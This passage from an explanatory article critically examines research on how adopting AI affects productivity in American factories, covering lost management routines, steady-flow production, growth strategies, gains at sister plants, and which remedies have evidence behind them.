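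The word "abandoned" is also an inference, because the reported estimates compare different plants' scores, not each plant's score before and after it adopted AI. Among older plants, a difference in management scores of about 0.05 standard deviations between those that named a lack of expertise and those that didn't would produce the whole 0.71. Well-managed old plants might be more aware that they lack expertise.

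McElheran and colleagues go on to calculate that lost routines explain roughly half of the TFP loss at older plants. They take the effect of management on productivity from the experiment in Indian textile plants, where one standard deviation of better management raised log productivity by 0.477. The calculation is

0.83 × 0.477 = 0.396 log points, or a loss of about 32 percent.

Lost routines account for about 35 percent of the total loss (0.396 of 1.133 log points). The paper instead compares the losses as percentages, 32 percent against 68 percent, which makes the share look like about half. Log points from several causes add up, but percentage losses don't. If lost routines cut a plant's output from 100 to 68 and other problems then cut it to 32, the other problems have removed 53 percent of what was left, not 36 percent.

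McElheran and colleagues gave a similar figure in the paper's April 2025 abstract, which attributed "roughly one-third" of older plants' losses to abandoned practices. McElheran told MIT Sloan that the share was "nearly one-third". The December 2025 version raised the estimate to roughly half.

Even 35 percent is too precise. The estimate of 0.83 could plausibly be between 0.05 and 1.6, and that range alone would put the share between 2 and 68 percent. The calculation also assumes that an American factory loses as much by dropping these practices as an Indian textile plant gained by adopting them.

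A more basic problem is that McElheran and colleagues controlled for each plant's management score when they estimated the loss of 1.133, so the estimate already leaves out at least part of any loss caused by worse management. If the control worked perfectly, the 0.396 would be added to the 1.133, and lost routines would account for 0.396 of 1.529, or about a quarter. But survey scores are imprecise, so the control removes only some of the effect. Lost routines may well have contributed to the loss, but these data can't show how much.

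### Steady production suits prediction

Factories that make large amounts of a few products seem to cope better with AI. In a continuous-flow plant, such as a paper mill, material passes through the same steps in the same order, so the sensors produce long, comparable records, and a pattern that held last month probably still holds today. Using the instrument, McElheran and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation more AI reduces labour productivity by 33 percent in continuous-flow plants, compared with 54 percent in all plants. The estimate for continuous-flow plants is imprecise and consistent with no loss, and the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

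*The Power of Prediction* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran, 2021) supports the same idea with more precise estimates for an older forecasting tool, predictive analytics. It covers more than 30,000 American factories in 2010 and 2015. The share using predictive analytics rose from 73 to 80 percent between those years. After controlling for machinery, management, education and other differences, factories that used it were about 1.5 percent more productive on average, but the gain appeared only in those with at least one of three complements.

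| Complement | Gain from predictive analytics with it | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer equipment in the top tenth of plants | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Share of graduates in the top quarter of plants | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Production designed for steady flow | 3.1% | 0.1% |

None of the gains in the last column is distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two columns is clearest for steady flow and least certain for computer equipment. Steady flow includes both continuous-flow plants and plants that group machines into cells for similar products.

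Plants with these features were also more likely to use predictive analytics, so the three complements pass both the co-adoption test and the performance test. The result for production type is particularly useful because fewer than 0.7 percent of plants switched to continuous flow each year, so few managers could have chosen it in response to good results from their forecasting software. The comparison is between plants in the same narrow industry, but those with continuous flow may still differ from the others in unmeasured ways.

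Unlike AI, predictive analytics shows no clear J-curve. Factories that adopted it between 2010 and 2015 performed about as well as non-users until 2013, moved ahead by 2014 and had caught up with earlier adopters by 2016. The data don't show exactly when each factory adopted it, so the averages could hide a short dip. If there was none, a likely reason is that a manager can read a sales forecast without rearranging the production line.

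### Firms seeking new markets

A factory that becomes more efficient gains little if it can't sell more. McElheran and colleagues scored firms on three strategies, based on how important each firm considered 14 business aims. Firms that put more weight on new products, new customers or new countries lost less from AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced value added by about 2.4 percent at firms with an average score on this strategy, and by 1 percent at firms scoring one point higher. Competing on low costs or on quality made no clear difference.

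The researchers' explanation is that firms entering new markets can spread the fixed costs of AI over more output, but other explanations are possible. The survey asked about strategy in 2017, when some firms had already been using AI for several years, so firms that did well with AI may have looked for new markets afterwards. The paper also identifies young companies with growth strategies as the main beneficiaries, but its published estimates test age and strategy separately, so they don't show whether a young firm gains more from a growth strategy than an old firm does.

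### Gains at sister plants

When one plant adopts AI, other plants in the same company may benefit from its data or its mistakes. McElheran and colleagues estimate that a plant's labour productivity is about 41 percent higher for each extra point of AI use at the company's other plants, holding its own AI use constant. In the same estimate, each extra point of the plant's own AI use lowers its productivity by 56 percent.

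Taken literally, these figures still mean a loss for the company. Suppose it has two equal plants that each produce 100 units, and one adopts AI. With staffing unchanged, the adopter's output falls to 44 and the other plant's rises to 141, so the total falls from 200 to 185. Having more plants hardly helps, because the AI index is an average across the other plants, so a single adopter raises it less in a larger company.

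The gain of 41 percent is also doubtful because it may reflect company size. The instrument for AI use elsewhere is the number of sister plants that did not report a lack of expertise, and companies with more plants will usually have more of these. Large companies may be more productive for reasons unrelated to AI, such as buying materials cheaply or having well-known brands. The reported controls include whether a plant belongs to a multi-plant company, but not how many plants the company has.

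Even a real gain at sister plants might not come from shared knowledge. If AI disrupts one factory, the company may move that factory's orders to another. The second factory then looks more productive because it is busier, although the company as a whole has gained nothing. Tracking orders across the company's plants would show whether this happened.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

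The best-supported remedy is to keep reviewing performance and displaying targets while the factory changes. The Indian experiment showed that structured management raises productivity without AI, so dropping these routines is probably a mistake, whether or not AI caused older American plants to lose them. The manager of the gear factory could have another employee take over the morning meeting before the inspector leaves.

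Reasonable evidence also supports starting where production is steady. A manager can't easily turn a custom-parts workshop into a continuous-flow plant, but a company with several factories can choose which one adopts AI first. By the same logic, a factory could start with its steadiest line, though neither American study compared lines within a plant.

Asking workers to help design the tool is promising but less well tested. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes a project at LEGO where staff who check parts for defects helped design an AI measuring aid. They rejected the augmented-reality glasses the researchers had planned and asked for a display built into the table. A later version needed only a phone camera on a stand. At the German carmaker, too, improvements came from operators' daily experience. These cases show that workers can spot practical problems early, but only a comparison with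 similar factories that didn't consult workers could show that doing so raises productivity.

The benefit of running the AI alongside the old process for a few weeks is also conjecture, but a manager can estimate whether it is worth the cost. Suppose keeping the human inspector for another month costs the gear factory $6,000 and a stopped assembly line costs $2,000 an hour. The overlap then pays for itself if it prevents three hours of stoppages. It would probably reveal the glare problem on the first sunny afternoon. If the factory needs extra stock in the meantime, the manager should set a date for reducing it, because a permanent buffer would keep hiding faults.

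The evidence doesn't show that avoiding job cuts would have prevented the losses. For the same fall in output, keeping all the staff lowers output per worker more than cutting jobs does. Keeping experienced workers is worthwhile only if their knowledge helps the factory recover, and the American data don't show which workers left or what they knew. A cautious manager could wait to cut jobs until the new process has run well for several months, since it is easier to dismiss an experienced inspector later than to replace one.
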